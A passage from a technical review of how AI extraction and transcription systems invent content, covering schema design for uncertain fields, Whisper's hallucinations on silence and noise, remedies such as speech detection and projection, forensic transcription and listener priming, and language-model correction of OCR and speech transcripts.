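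The option to give no answer helped GPT-5.5, but most of the open models did not use it. In another run, Usman enforced the schema on five open models and allowed null or "insufficient evidence", but they never returned either for the fields about people's reactions. When the field was required, telling models not to infer a reaction made no difference for four of six models, with only ten trials each.

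The type of field also affected whether the model invented an answer. When GPT-5.5 filled in a support ticket for a call that nobody had transcribed, it picked a mood for the customer from the permitted list in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and it could write "no quote available". A model could likewise write "illegible" in a free-text field for a drug's name.

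*PhantomFill* used only text, and the evidence was missing entirely. A smudge usually leaves some strokes, so the effect on scanned forms could be quite different in size. The nearest comparison is by Pather and colleagues, who tried one template with empty fields and another that listed the permitted values for many fields but never included null among them.

Adding the lists didn't lead the best models to fill in more empty fields. The hallucination rate stayed at 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6% for GPT-5.4. The lists were only part of the prompt, so the models could still answer null, and the prompt told them to do so for many empty boxes. GPT-5 Mini's rate, however, rose from 7% to 17%. It often returned the whole list instead of choosing a value, and its accuracy fell from 71% to 57%.

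The lists did help with uncommon answers. When each possible answer counted equally, however rare, Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 score rose from 0.39 to 0.66 and GPT-5.4's from 0.30 to 0.56. Overall accuracy rose by only one to four points for the better models, because the same few answers appear on most forms. The lists should, however, include a value for illegible writing.

The prompt also contained conflicting instructions about inference. The models were not supposed to infer missing information, but they had to work out some values, such as a "none" box that depends on all the answers about the patient's own conditions.

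A safer design would give each important field a status (read, doubtful, illegible or nothing written) and a value that may be null. OpenAI's software writes fields in the order the schema lists them, so if the status came first, the model would have to judge legibility before it wrote a reading. None of these studies tested such a design, and the open models in *PhantomFill* might well choose "read" every time.

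### Keeping only what the page supports

Another approach is to check the model's output and delete anything the page doesn't support. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) describes a phone app that does this. The app's design treats a missing drug as less harmful than an invented one because the user still has the paper prescription. That reasoning wouldn't apply in a hospital that throws the paper away.

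In the original version, an OCR program read the photograph and a very small language model picked out the drugs. A set of rules then removed any name that didn't appear in the OCR text on a line that looked like a prescription. The app produced 45 wrong drug names over 49 photographs without the rules, and one with the rules and a quality check that rejected blurred photographs, so the rules don't account for the whole drop.

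The rules removed no correct drugs, but the app had found only six of the 76 drugs in the photographs and none of the 45 handwritten ones. One cause was a fault in how the app cropped lines of text. When a line of handwriting sloped, the crop was so tall that the OCR program read it as blank.

The app's check on frequency and duration introduced errors. It replaced the model's values with any it found within 50 characters of the drug's name, a range that sometimes extended into the next line. For example, it changed atorvastatin from once a day to twice a day because the line for metformin was nearby. In three variants of the app, this check caused seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named drugs.

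Jayaraman then corrected the cutting fault, limited the number check to the drug's own line and switched to a larger model that could see the image. The new version found 67% of the drugs, including 20 of the 45 handwritten ones, and produced no wrong names. It took 61 seconds per photograph, up from about 12. All the handwriting came from one person, and Jayaraman designed the changes using the test photographs, so the app may do worse on other prescriptions. Users also may not notice when it misses a drug, for example if the screen shows two entries and the paper lists three.

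A model can also show where it found a value so that a clinician can check it quickly. In *RAPTOR+*, Abioye, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a box around the source of each value on synthetic referral forms for suspected bowel cancer. Claude Opus 4.6 read 95.2% of the values correctly and drew a box for 82% of the fields. But it gave the right value with at least half of the box in the right place for only 1.0% of the fields, so a clinician who relied on its boxes would mostly look at the wrong part of the form.

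After training on 176 forms, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right value and a usable box for 75.4% of fields, up from 37.2%. The trained models often returned null when they couldn't locate the evidence, which would send the field to a clinician. This should catch values with no source on the page, but not necessarily silent completions, because a model can draw an accurate box around a smudge and still guess what it says.

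### Numbers on photographed ultrasound reports

Despite the errors described so far, language models make far fewer mistakes on poor photographs of printed reports than OCR software that uses little knowledge of language. For *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025), Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues collected pregnancy ultrasound reports that staff at an Indian hospital had photographed with their phones. Many of the photographs were blurred, tilted or in shadow, and some showed text from the back of the page. The researchers transcribed 60 reports by hand and compared eight systems.

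| System | Character error rate | Word error rate | Numbers exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 18.9% | 27.6% | 75.6% |
| Surya | 13.5% | 22.0% | 82.1% |
| PaddleOCR | 11.1% | 18.3% | 67.4% |
| docTR | 10.8% | 17.3% | 88.4% |
| GOT-OCR 2.0 | 10.1% | 39.5% | 83.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 4.0% | 9.6% | 92.7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 3.5% | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.1% | 7.8% | 95.0% |

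The three general-purpose vision-language models at the bottom of the table had less than half the character error rate of any other system. Their scores changed little with blur or shadow, whereas Tesseract's got much worse. For a clinic that needs searchable reports and can't send them to an outside company, these models are the better choice on accuracy. But they are slower. Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 55 seconds per page, while docTR took less than one.

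The researchers didn't isolate how much of this lead comes from knowledge of language. The models may also cope better with tilted pages and find lines of text more reliably. GOT-OCR 2.0 also writes text with a language decoder but did much worse, mainly because it put spaces in the wrong places.

The general-purpose models' lead over docTR was smaller on numbers. docTR made about 3.5 times as many character errors as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but got only 2.3 times as many numbers wrong. The researchers found no significant difference on numbers between docTR and either of the other two general-purpose models. If language knowledge helps with transcription, the lead should be smaller on numbers, because the exact digits of a measurement are hard to predict from the words around it.

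Even the best model got about one number in 20 wrong or left it out. The study doesn't separate those two errors, so it doesn't show how many wrong measurements would look believable. The number score is still more useful here than the character error rate, which the researchers calculated after removing all punctuation, including decimal points. That rate would therefore count a fetal length of 2.5 cm transcribed as 25 cm as correct.

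For the three general-purpose models, a report's character error rate had almost no relation to its share of correct numbers after the researchers controlled for the report's length and number of digits. They take this as a sign that the models preserve numbers well. It also means a report with nearly perfect wording could contain a wrong measurement, so a clinician would need to check the numbers against the photograph.

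## Silence, noise and indistinct speech in recordings

Recordings often contain stretches with no words, such as a pause, a passing truck or music. The correct transcript there is empty, but a speech recogniser that generates text may produce a sentence anyway, much as vision-language models wrote plausible words for unreadable parts of the Uruguayan microfilm. Most of the research on this concerns Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle and Microsoft offered Whisper on their cloud platforms, and that users had downloaded one version more than 4.2 million times in a month.

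### How Whisper turns silence into sentences

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts of uneven quality. Like the vision-language models, Whisper has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes in audio segments of up to 30 seconds, and the decoder writes text token by token. If a segment contains only noise, the language prior largely determines the output.

To catch invented text, Whisper's decoder also produces a probability that the segment contains no speech, and by default the program discards the text if that probability is above 0.6. But Whisper has no separate speech detector (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*), so the same decoder produces both the invented text and the probability used to reject it.

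Mishearing differs from hallucination because it starts from real speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "the sky" transcribed as "this guy". Both errors can occur in one transcript. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a speaker who said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper misheard this as "Take the bread and add butter", then added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl. On a second run, the first sentence was the same but the addition was about egg wash.

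A reader can sometimes work out what was said by reading the misheard words aloud, as with "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins". That doesn't work for the mixing bowl, because nothing in the recording sounds like it.

### Speakers with and without aphasia

Koenecke and colleagues ran the first large outside test of the problem in April and May 2023. They used 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with a control group and with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran each segment through Whisper twice. A program picked out segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the reference transcript, and the researchers checked these by hand.

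The researchers confirmed invented text in the transcripts of 187 segments (1.4%). Over the two runs, 312 of about 26,300 transcripts (1.2%) contained it. The researchers judged 38% of the 312 to be potentially harmful, or roughly one in 220 of all transcripts. These included descriptions of violence, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and text that imitated a video presenter or referred the reader to a website.

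The true rate may have been higher, because the method compares two runs and misses any invented phrase that appeared in both.

Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. On average, 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group, and the researchers suspect that these pauses cause the invented text. Their regression supports this, but the effect is modest. Its coefficients imply that raising the voiceless share from 15% to 41% increases the odds of invented text by about 28%, while adding ten words to a segment increases them by about 75%. Among speakers with aphasia, the voiceless share was only slightly higher in segments with invented text (42.4%) than in the others (40.6%).

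When the researchers re-ran the 187 segments through Whisper in December 2023, only 12 of the transcripts still contained invented text. The segments had failed 83% of the time in the earlier runs, so chance can't explain the drop. The researchers think it was probably due to an update to Whisper. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no comparable inventions for the same segments. But the researchers had selected these segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison doesn't show how often the other services fail on other recordings.

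### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

Barański and colleagues used clips without speech, so any words in the transcript were invented. In their first experiment, they gave Whisper's large-v3 version 301,317 clips, including animal sounds, traffic, artificial noise and pure silence. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 121,378 of them, or 40.3%.

The most common outputs were "thank you" (24.8% of the invented transcripts), "thanks for watching" (10.3%) and "so" (3.8%). Several hundred clips produced a subtitling credit to "the amara org community". The researchers attribute such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts. Subtitles often show thanks or credits while only music is playing, so the model may have learned to associate these phrases with music. A few outputs, such as "meow", partly matched the sound, though nobody said the word. About 9% of the invented transcripts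 repeated the same words in a loop.

A second experiment varied the length of 200 clips by cutting them or joining them together:

| Clip length | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% |

The same sound often produced different text when the clip length changed. But length can't be the whole explanation, because in a third experiment Whisper wrote text for about 41% of 8,272 clips that were all 10 seconds long.

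Silence and noise can also spoil the transcript of nearby speech. The researchers took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added silence or other sounds before the speech, after it or both. The share of transcripts containing a loop or a phrase from their list of commonly invented ones was 0.3% with 1-second additions and 44.5% with 30-second additions. Silence was almost as harmful as other sounds (17.1% against 21.1% across all lengths). Someone who leaves a recorder running after a meeting could therefore end up with invented sentences in the minutes.

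How often Whisper invents text depends heavily on how researchers run and score the test. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper large-v3 wrote something for 99.97% of the clips in UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short recordings of city sounds. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report 76.08%, but they count only text that passed Whisper's no-speech check, which probably explains much of the gap. The higher figure also sounds worse than it is, because Whisper transcribed 55% of the clips as "so" and only 8.5% of the invented transcripts were longer than five tokens.

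Wang and colleagues also tested a CTC-based recogniser, which has no text-generating decoder. It wrote text for 13.5% of the same clips, so removing the decoder helps a great deal but doesn't solve the problem.

### Remedies and the speech they can delete

One remedy is to run a speech detector first and transcribe only the parts where it detects a voice. In Barański and colleagues' recordings with added sounds, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8% without any remedy, because it inserted so many words. A detector called Silero reduced the rate to 8.0%, while an older one, WebRTC, reduced it only to 68.3%.

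Detectors can mistake noise for speech. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Silero classified only 61% of environmental noise clips correctly, so the rest would have gone on to the recogniser. A detector can also discard real speech, such as a mumbled answer. In Barański and colleagues' set-up, the program joined the parts the detector kept into a single file, so a deleted answer would leave no gap in the transcript.

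Another remedy is to delete phrases that the model is known to invent from the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues listed a phrase if it appeared more than four times in transcripts of clips without speech and was unlikely in ordinary English. "Thank you", the most frequent invention, stays in the transcript because it is too common in real conversation to meet the second condition. The filter would delete "Thanks for watching" even when a presenter said it. The program also removes loops of repeated text, so it could delete words that a speaker actually repeated.

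This filter reduced the word error rate to 17.1%, or to 6.5% when combined with Silero. The paper reports that no hallucinations remained after filtering, but it counts only loops and listed phrases, which the filter is designed to remove. The remaining word errors show that the filter did not fully repair the transcripts.

*Calm-Whisper* changes the model itself. Each layer of large-v3's decoder has 20 self-attention heads, units that relate the next token to the text so far. Wang and colleagues switched off the heads one position at a time and measured how often the model still wrote text when given recordings of city sounds. Switching off three positions together cut the rate from 99.97% to 24.1%, but raised the word error rate on clearly read audiobooks from 2.12% to 3.57%.

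The researchers then switched the heads back on and retrained only those three in each layer, using 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. This cut the rate to 15.5% with almost no loss on the audiobooks (2.19%). When they retrained the whole decoder in the same way, it wrote text for 0.01% of the noise clips, but its word error rate on speech was 100%, the same as a model that never writes anything. The version with only three heads retrained per layer might also drop some faint or slurred speech, which audiobooks don't test.

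Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method, from September 2026, needs no retraining. They first collected the decoder's internal states for two groups of noise clips, those that produced text and those that correctly produced none. They paired the clips, subtracted one state from the other and found the main directions in which the groups differed. While Whisper runs, the program removes the part of each state that lies along those directions. For a single direction b of length 1, the formula is:

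new state = h − α (h · b) b

Here h is the original state and α sets the strength. In an invented example with two numbers, the second of which stands for the tendency to invent text, h is (3, 4), b is (0, 1) and α is 1. The product h · b is 4, so the new state is (3, 0). For large-v3, the researchers removed four directions at one layer. This raises the no-speech probability for noise, so Whisper's ordinary check rejects more of it.

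Always removing the directions also makes transcripts of real speech worse. The researchers therefore made a gated version, which first runs Whisper normally and removes the directions only if the no-speech probability is at least 5%. The table compares the remedies on large-v3. The first column averages results from three collections of noise clips, and the other two show results from clearly read audiobooks.

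| Remedy | Noise clips with text | Word error rate | Speech clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Phrase filter | 44.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Speech detection (WhisperX) | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Projection, gated | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Projection, always on | 0.9% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

The gated version left slightly less invented text than speech detection, but it rejected nearly 3% of clear speech. Speech detection looks better for most recordings, unless running a second model is impractical. The phrase filter did badly partly because the researchers built its list from only 1,200 clips, far fewer than Barański and colleagues used.

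Lowering the no-speech threshold is simpler than projection and may be enough for some versions of Whisper. When the threshold was lowered from 0.6 to 0.4 for the medium-sized model, the share of noise clips for which it produced text fell from 29.5% to 13.1%, and it rejected only 0.8% of speech clips. Projection at the default threshold cut that share to 5.1% but rejected 7.0% of speech clips.

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted Whisper's encoder. They used a second network to separate the encoder's internal states into features, then changed the features linked to invented text. For Whisper large-v3, the share of clips without speech that produced text fell from 86.9% to 27.3%.

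To avoid losing real speech unnoticed, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping uncertain segments and flagging them for a person to check.

### Newer speech models

Newer recognisers also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, includes a test on files of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR did so for 29.3%. The paper's own model, which learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is, wrote text for 4.5%. The ideal result is no output, so the test doesn't show whether any of the models would mark an inaudible passage.

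Some newer models may have inherited the fault. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that the developers of Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper trained them on Whisper's transcripts. But according to Wang and colleagues, Distil-Whisper's developers kept only transcripts with few word errors, and found that their model invented less text on long recordings than Whisper did.

Pure noise is also easier to handle than half-audible speech, because a model can transcribe it correctly by writing nothing. A careful transcript of an indistinct conversation has to include the audible words and mark the unclear passages.

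### Covert recordings

Police often record suspects with a hidden microphone far from the speakers. Loakes (2022) concluded that automatic systems cannot transcribe such recordings or prove that a transcript is right, although some lawyers hope that software can settle what was said.

Loakes (2024), in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, repeated the test with eight newer systems. The recording was 44 seconds of a band rehearsal, with four speakers, instruments and overlapping talk. It had problems similar to those of covert recordings, though it wasn't covert itself, and one of the speakers could confirm the 116 words. The table gives four of the attempts, with counts of correct and wrong words calculated from the published percentages.

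| System | Words written | Correct | Wrong | Share of the 116 words missed or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, March 2023 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 82% |
| Sonix | 53 | 20 | 33 | 83% |
| Descript, August 2023 | 59 | 31 | 28 | 73% |
| Whisper, June 2023 | 80 | 58 | 22 | 50% |

Whisper's March attempt and Sonix have almost the same error rate, although all of Whisper's words were right and most of Sonix's were wrong. Where a musician asked about a hand signal, Sonix wrote "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?" In a criminal case, investigators might take that line seriously. Loakes notes that an older version of Descript, which wrote only three words, was arguably useful for forensic purposes because it left no doubtful content.

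Later versions of Whisper produced more text, and more of it was wrong. Small technical differences, such as file compression, also changed the transcript. In August 2023, Whisper correctly transcribed a musician's question about "another big drum fill" from an uncompressed file, but from a compressed copy of the same recording it wrote "What about not being comfortable with my weight?"

People also find such audio hard to transcribe. Loakes describes an experiment in which 40 people transcribed part of the same recording, and the best 11 got between 50% and 62% of it right. Whisper's best attempt was about as accurate as the lowest scores among those 11. Loakes still advises against using Whisper for evidence, because a real case has no reference transcript, so nobody would know which words were right. These systems all date from 2023, and current ones may well recognise more of the words.

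### How a transcript changes what people hear

Courts usually play the recording alongside the transcript, but jurors may still miss the transcript's errors because reading a suggested phrase can change what people hear, an effect known as priming.

Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, first had 76 people listen to a minute of audio from a real murder trial without any help. Only one wrote "Adelaide bank account", a phrase Fraser had made up to roughly fit some of the syllables, though 19 others wrote "bank account". Fraser then asked 37 of the listeners whether they could find the full phrase. All 37 located it; 25 said they definitely heard it and 12 said they thought they did.

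The phrase also affected what they heard in another part of the recording. Before the suggestion, 3% wrote "bank" there. Afterwards, 37% of those who tried again wrote it.

The other 39 listeners looked for "At the start we made a pact", an inaccurate line from the police transcript that had helped to convict the defendant. The line fits the sounds poorly and nobody had heard it without help, but 11 listeners heard it in the expected place once Fraser suggested it. A wrong phrase is therefore much more persuasive when it fits the sounds.

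Priming can also make people hear words where there may be none. *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) used an emergency call that David Bain made in New Zealand in 1994, after finding his family murdered. Before Bain's retrial in 2009, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides rejected this reading. The jury never heard the passage and acquitted Bain.

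None of the 50 students in the experiment heard the false confession without help. About half accepted it once the researchers suggested it, mostly with confidence. The number who heard no words fell from 19 to 7 after a first suggestion, which was either the false confession or "I can't breathe". A judge or lawyer may therefore feel sure of the words only because they read them before listening.

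Neither experiment used an automatic transcript, but the same effect could make Whisper's invented text hard to catch. Someone who reads an invented sentence and then checks it against the noisy audio may think they hear those words. A mark such as [inaudible] doesn't suggest any words, so it should be less likely to have this effect.

### Police interviews and human checking

Police interviews are much clearer than covert recordings, so software is more likely to transcribe them accurately. In England and Wales, police clerks type up the interviews and often summarise long passages, and these summaries can omit details that matter at trial. *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews* (Harrington, 2023) tested whether an automatic transcript could serve as a first draft.

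Harrington tested services from Amazon, Google and Rev on 32 short utterances, with and without added noise. The utterances came from mock interviews with four men, two with a standard southern English accent and two from West Yorkshire. Amazon did best, with a word error rate that ranged from 13.9% for clean southern speech to 26.4% for noisy Yorkshire speech. Accent didn't have a statistically significant effect on the error rate, but the Yorkshire speakers' transcripts contained more errors that could do damage. Real interviews would probably be harder to transcribe, because Harrington left out almost all names and avoided passages with false starts.

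Harrington describes an earlier experiment in which correcting a draft transcript took longer than typing from scratch once the error rate reached about 30%. The participants did not notice that the draft was slowing them down until the error rate reached about 45%.

The kind of error also matters, not just the number. If a suspect says "packet of gum in the car", a transcript that reads "gum in car" leaves out three words but keeps the meaning. A transcript that replaces three words has the same error rate but could make an innocent remark sound incriminating. Missing words are also easier to notice, because the transcript has fewer syllables than the recording.

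More accurate systems still make plausible errors that change the meaning. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, in *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, ran CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper for word-for-word transcripts, on interviews with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. The error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were wrong words. Of those wrong words, 32.4% changed the meaning but still made sense in context, which is about 20 such errors per 1,000 words. Nearly two thirds of these also sounded like the real word, which, judging by Fraser's results, would make them especially persuasive to a listener.

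People who check the transcripts do miss such errors. Harrington, in *Written evidence (POL0002)*, a submission to a House of Lords inquiry, describes an experiment in which participants corrected an automatic transcript. The software had transcribed "But yeah, no" as "Yeah I know", turning a denial into an admission, and only 40% of participants corrected it. Harrington accepts that software might help with clear police interviews if trained people check its output, but sees no place for it with poor-quality covert recordings. Several police forces are already exploring automatic transcription for emergency calls and body-worn camera footage, which often have background noise and distant speakers.

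Human transcripts can be badly wrong too. Harrington's submission describes a recording in which police thought the speakers were discussing weights of drugs, but the speakers were talking about how much they could lift in the gym. Forensic experts try to avoid this kind of error by starting with no information about the case and usually writing several drafts before they learn any. A clerk who starts from an automatic transcript loses that protection, because the clerk reads a suggested wording before listening.

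## Correcting garbled text without the page or the recording

Many pipelines use a language model to correct transcripts from the text alone, without the page or recording that a clerk could check. Libraries are particularly interested in this approach because they digitised millions of old pages with weaker OCR software and can rarely afford to process them again. The model can often detect that a word is wrong, but it can't check the page to see what the word was.

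### Words that context can restore and digits that it can't

In an invented example, OCR software turns a line of a clinic note into "pt den1es ch█st pain, BP 1█0/80", where █ marks a character it couldn't recognise. As with the smudged dose, the best reading depends on the language prior and on how likely the software was to garble each possible original this way.

"den1es" is probably "denies", because OCR software often confuses "i" with "1" and "pt denies" is a stock phrase in clinical notes. For "ch█st", "chest" is the only common English word that fits. The software would produce "1█0" from 120 as readily as from 130 or 160, so the only guide to the missing digit is the prior, meaning how common each reading is. Suppose that 45% of readings of this form are 120/80, 25% are 130/80, 15% are 110/80 and the rest are something else. The best guess is 120/80, and it will be wrong 55% of the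 time.

A good repair is therefore "pt denies chest pain, BP 1█0/80". It restores the two words, keeps the gap, and leaves "pt" alone because the abbreviation isn't an error. Writing "BP 120/80" would be a silent completion that could make a patient with high blood pressure look healthy. Leaving the line unchanged would be safer than guessing the digit, but a search for "chest pain" would miss it.

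At least the █ shows where the digit is missing. If the software had misread 120 as 180, the text would contain no sign of an error, and a corrector would have no good reason to change it.

Language models have been good at repairing recoverable damage for some time. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) measured how well they could restore sentences with shuffled letters. Even with every word scrambled, GPT-4 reduced the edit distance to the original sentences by about 96%, compared with about 73% for GPT-3.5. But a scrambled word still contains all its letters, so it is much more like "den1es" than like the missing digit.

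### Old books and newspapers

In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 200 English passages from eighteenth-century books and 200 Finnish passages from newspapers of 1836 to 1918. The average character error rate in the collections was 7% for English and 9% for Finnish. The table shows the share of the error that five of the models removed. A negative figure means the model made the text worse.

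| Model | English | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.1% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.7% | −47.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 35.6% | −19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | −65.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | −14.9% | −76.5% |

None of the open models officially supports Finnish, which probably explains much of the difference.

The results also depend on the scoring. Before comparing texts, the researchers replaced some old letter forms with modern ones, such as the long "s" in English and "w" for "v" in Finnish. Without this step, GPT-4o's gain in English would have been 34.9%, and its gain in Finnish would have become a loss of 10.1%. Modernised letters help people search a collection, but they are errors in a faithful copy.

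The Llama models also tended to add a list of their corrections, which a program had to remove. Without that step, Llama-3.1-70B's English result would have been a loss of 53.6%. The researchers had also excluded about a tenth of the English pages, many because large blocks of text were out of order or missing, and no corrector could restore a missing block from the OCR output alone.

Specialised training has since produced much better results. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, compared systems from four teams on English, French and German texts from the seventeenth to the twentieth century. They measured errors with a rate similar to the character error rate, except that it can't exceed 100% and excludes differences in capitals and punctuation.

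| System | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.15% | 1.76% | 2.86% |
| BnF-Mistral, best run | 0.46% | 0.42% | 0.61% |
| BLOCR | 0.70% | 0.96% | 1.53% |
| L3i | 1.80% | 1.45% | 2.02% |
| Zakaria-ENSIAS | 1.76% | 1.85% | Incomplete |

The winning team, from the National Library of France and Mistral AI, trained its model further on about 80 billion tokens, including many historical documents. A checking step sent suspicious corrections back for up to three more attempts, which reduced the share flagged from 42% to 6%. BLOCR, from the British Library, prompted general models without extra training.

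On French text, Zakaria-ENSIAS, which used the small model Qwen3-8B, improved many more passages than it worsened. The overall error rate still rose, so a minority of passages must have become much worse.

### Damage to nearly clean pages

The competition included 30 scored German book pages at each of three noise levels. In *Rewrite, Then Veto*, Fonseca Cacho (2026) ran several general models on the same pages.

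| Error rate | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.40% | 2.40% | 5.46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.19% | 1.87% | 4.25% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.48% | 1.58% | 5.51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.27% | 2.08% | 4.33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with a filter | 0.33% | 0.95% | 2.35% |
| Best competition system | 0.29% | 0.54% | 0.82% |

On the cleanest pages, the three unfiltered models raised the error rate roughly threefold or more. Qwen3-32B's consistency score implies that it worsened 29 of the 30 pages and improved none.

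Correction is more likely to make clean text worse because there are few errors to fix and many correct words to spoil. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model fixes 40% of wrong words and spoils 1% of correct ones. On a page of 1,000 words with 50 errors, it fixes 20 words and spoils about 10, leaving about 40 errors. On a page of the same length with 5 errors, it fixes 2 and still spoils about 10, leaving about 13. For this model, correction reduces the number of errors only if more than about 2.4% of the words are wrong.

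The filter in the table is a much smaller model that reverses the changes it predicts are unlikely to help. It lowered the overall error rate of all five models in Fonseca Cacho's first test. But it raised the winning system's rate from 0.50% to 0.65%, because most of that system's changes were right, including most of those the filter reversed.

A model can fail to correct errors even when it is told where they are. In another experiment, Fonseca Cacho marked the exact location of every error for Qwen3-8B and asked for a replacement for each one. The error rate rose from 2.75% to 5.62%. Of the 3,261 marked pieces of text that the model changed, only 331 matched the correct version. In 970 cases, it returned the faulty text followed by words copied from the next part of the passage. Rewriting whole passages worked better for this model, even though it made unnecessary changes.

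The same small model did badly on modern Spanish books and articles about the Visigoths. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B to correct the output of five text-extraction programs, and overall accuracy fell for all five. For Marker, the best program, character accuracy fell from 98.7% to 82.8%, and on clean scans it fell from 99.6% to 51.7%. Mistaken spelling corrections could hardly affect half the characters on a page, so the model probably also dropped or added long stretches of text.

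Small models seem especially prone to adding text when they correct garbled input. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports character error rates as low as 1.53% after correction of historical newspapers, but the smaller models tended to add text instead of repairing it.

### Lists of candidate transcripts

A speech recogniser can supply a candidate list of its most likely transcripts of a sentence, often five. If a doctor dictates a blood pressure and the candidates are "one thirty over eighty" and "one thirteen over eighty", the corrector has evidence from the sound that the first number isn't 120. The recogniser can also supply a confidence score for each word. A low score for "thirty" would mark that word as doubtful but wouldn't show what the alternatives are.

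The corrector can either choose one of the recogniser's candidate transcripts or write a new one. *Can Generative Large Language Models Perform ASR Error Correction?* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods with ChatGPT and reported gains for two kinds of recogniser. *HyPoradise* (2023) paired more than 334,000 lists of candidates with correct transcripts and showed that models can restore words that appear in none of the candidates.

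This freedom can help when a language has little training data. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, tested West Frisian, which has about 400,000 speakers. On a public test set, the recogniser's first choice had a word error rate of 13.5%. GPT-5.1 reduced this to 12.1% by choosing from five candidates and to 8.9% by writing its own version. Always choosing the best of the five would have given 9.6%. In one sentence, all five candidates got the word "mar" ("only") wrong, and GPT-5.1 restored it.

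The researchers also recorded sentences from a storybook with no online edition and others written for the study, so the model was unlikely to have seen them. It reduced the error rate even more on these sentences, from 21.1% to 13.8%.

GPT-5.1 fixed four or five errors for each new one it introduced. On the public set, it fixed 1,751 errors and introduced 422, and on the unpublished sentences it fixed 1,129 and introduced 222. It improved 54.9% of the unpublished sentences and worsened 7.5%. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, slightly raised the error rate on the public set.

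Candidate lists help much less when the microphone has missed the words. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) used recordings of meetings and dinner parties made with distant microphones. The recogniser's word error rate was 30% for the meetings and 64% for the dinner parties. Given five candidates and ten worked examples, Gemini 3.8 Flash removed only 6% of the word errors in the meetings and 5% in the dinner parties. Always picking the best candidate would have removed 28% and 27%.

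The team then simulated asking the speaker to repeat short passages that the recogniser had probably got wrong. No real speakers took part. For the meetings, this removed 16% of the errors when the reply was a close microphone's recording and 23% when it was synthetic speech. Both results took about six units of repetition per minute, with each interruption counted as one unit and each repeated word as a twentieth of a unit. That is a lot to ask of people in a meeting, but a repetition gives the system new evidence, which a text-only corrector never has.

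### Correct transcripts made wrong

Word error rate can hide damage, because repairs and new errors cancel out. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, separate them:

fall in word error rate = words repaired − words damaged + extra words removed

Each term is a share of the words in the correct transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected transcripts from a separate recogniser and its own first drafts, in each case with and without the audio. The table shows how many of the error-free transcripts it added errors to.

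| Recordings | Recogniser's text, no audio | Recogniser's text, with audio | Own draft, no audio | Own draft, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 18.1% | 2.6% | 31.9% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 4.0% | 3.0% | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| English medical dictation | 13.8% | 6.9% | 12.8% | 2.3% |

In the medical dictation, text-only correction repaired 2.06% of the recogniser's words but introduced enough new errors to raise the word error rate by 0.05 points.

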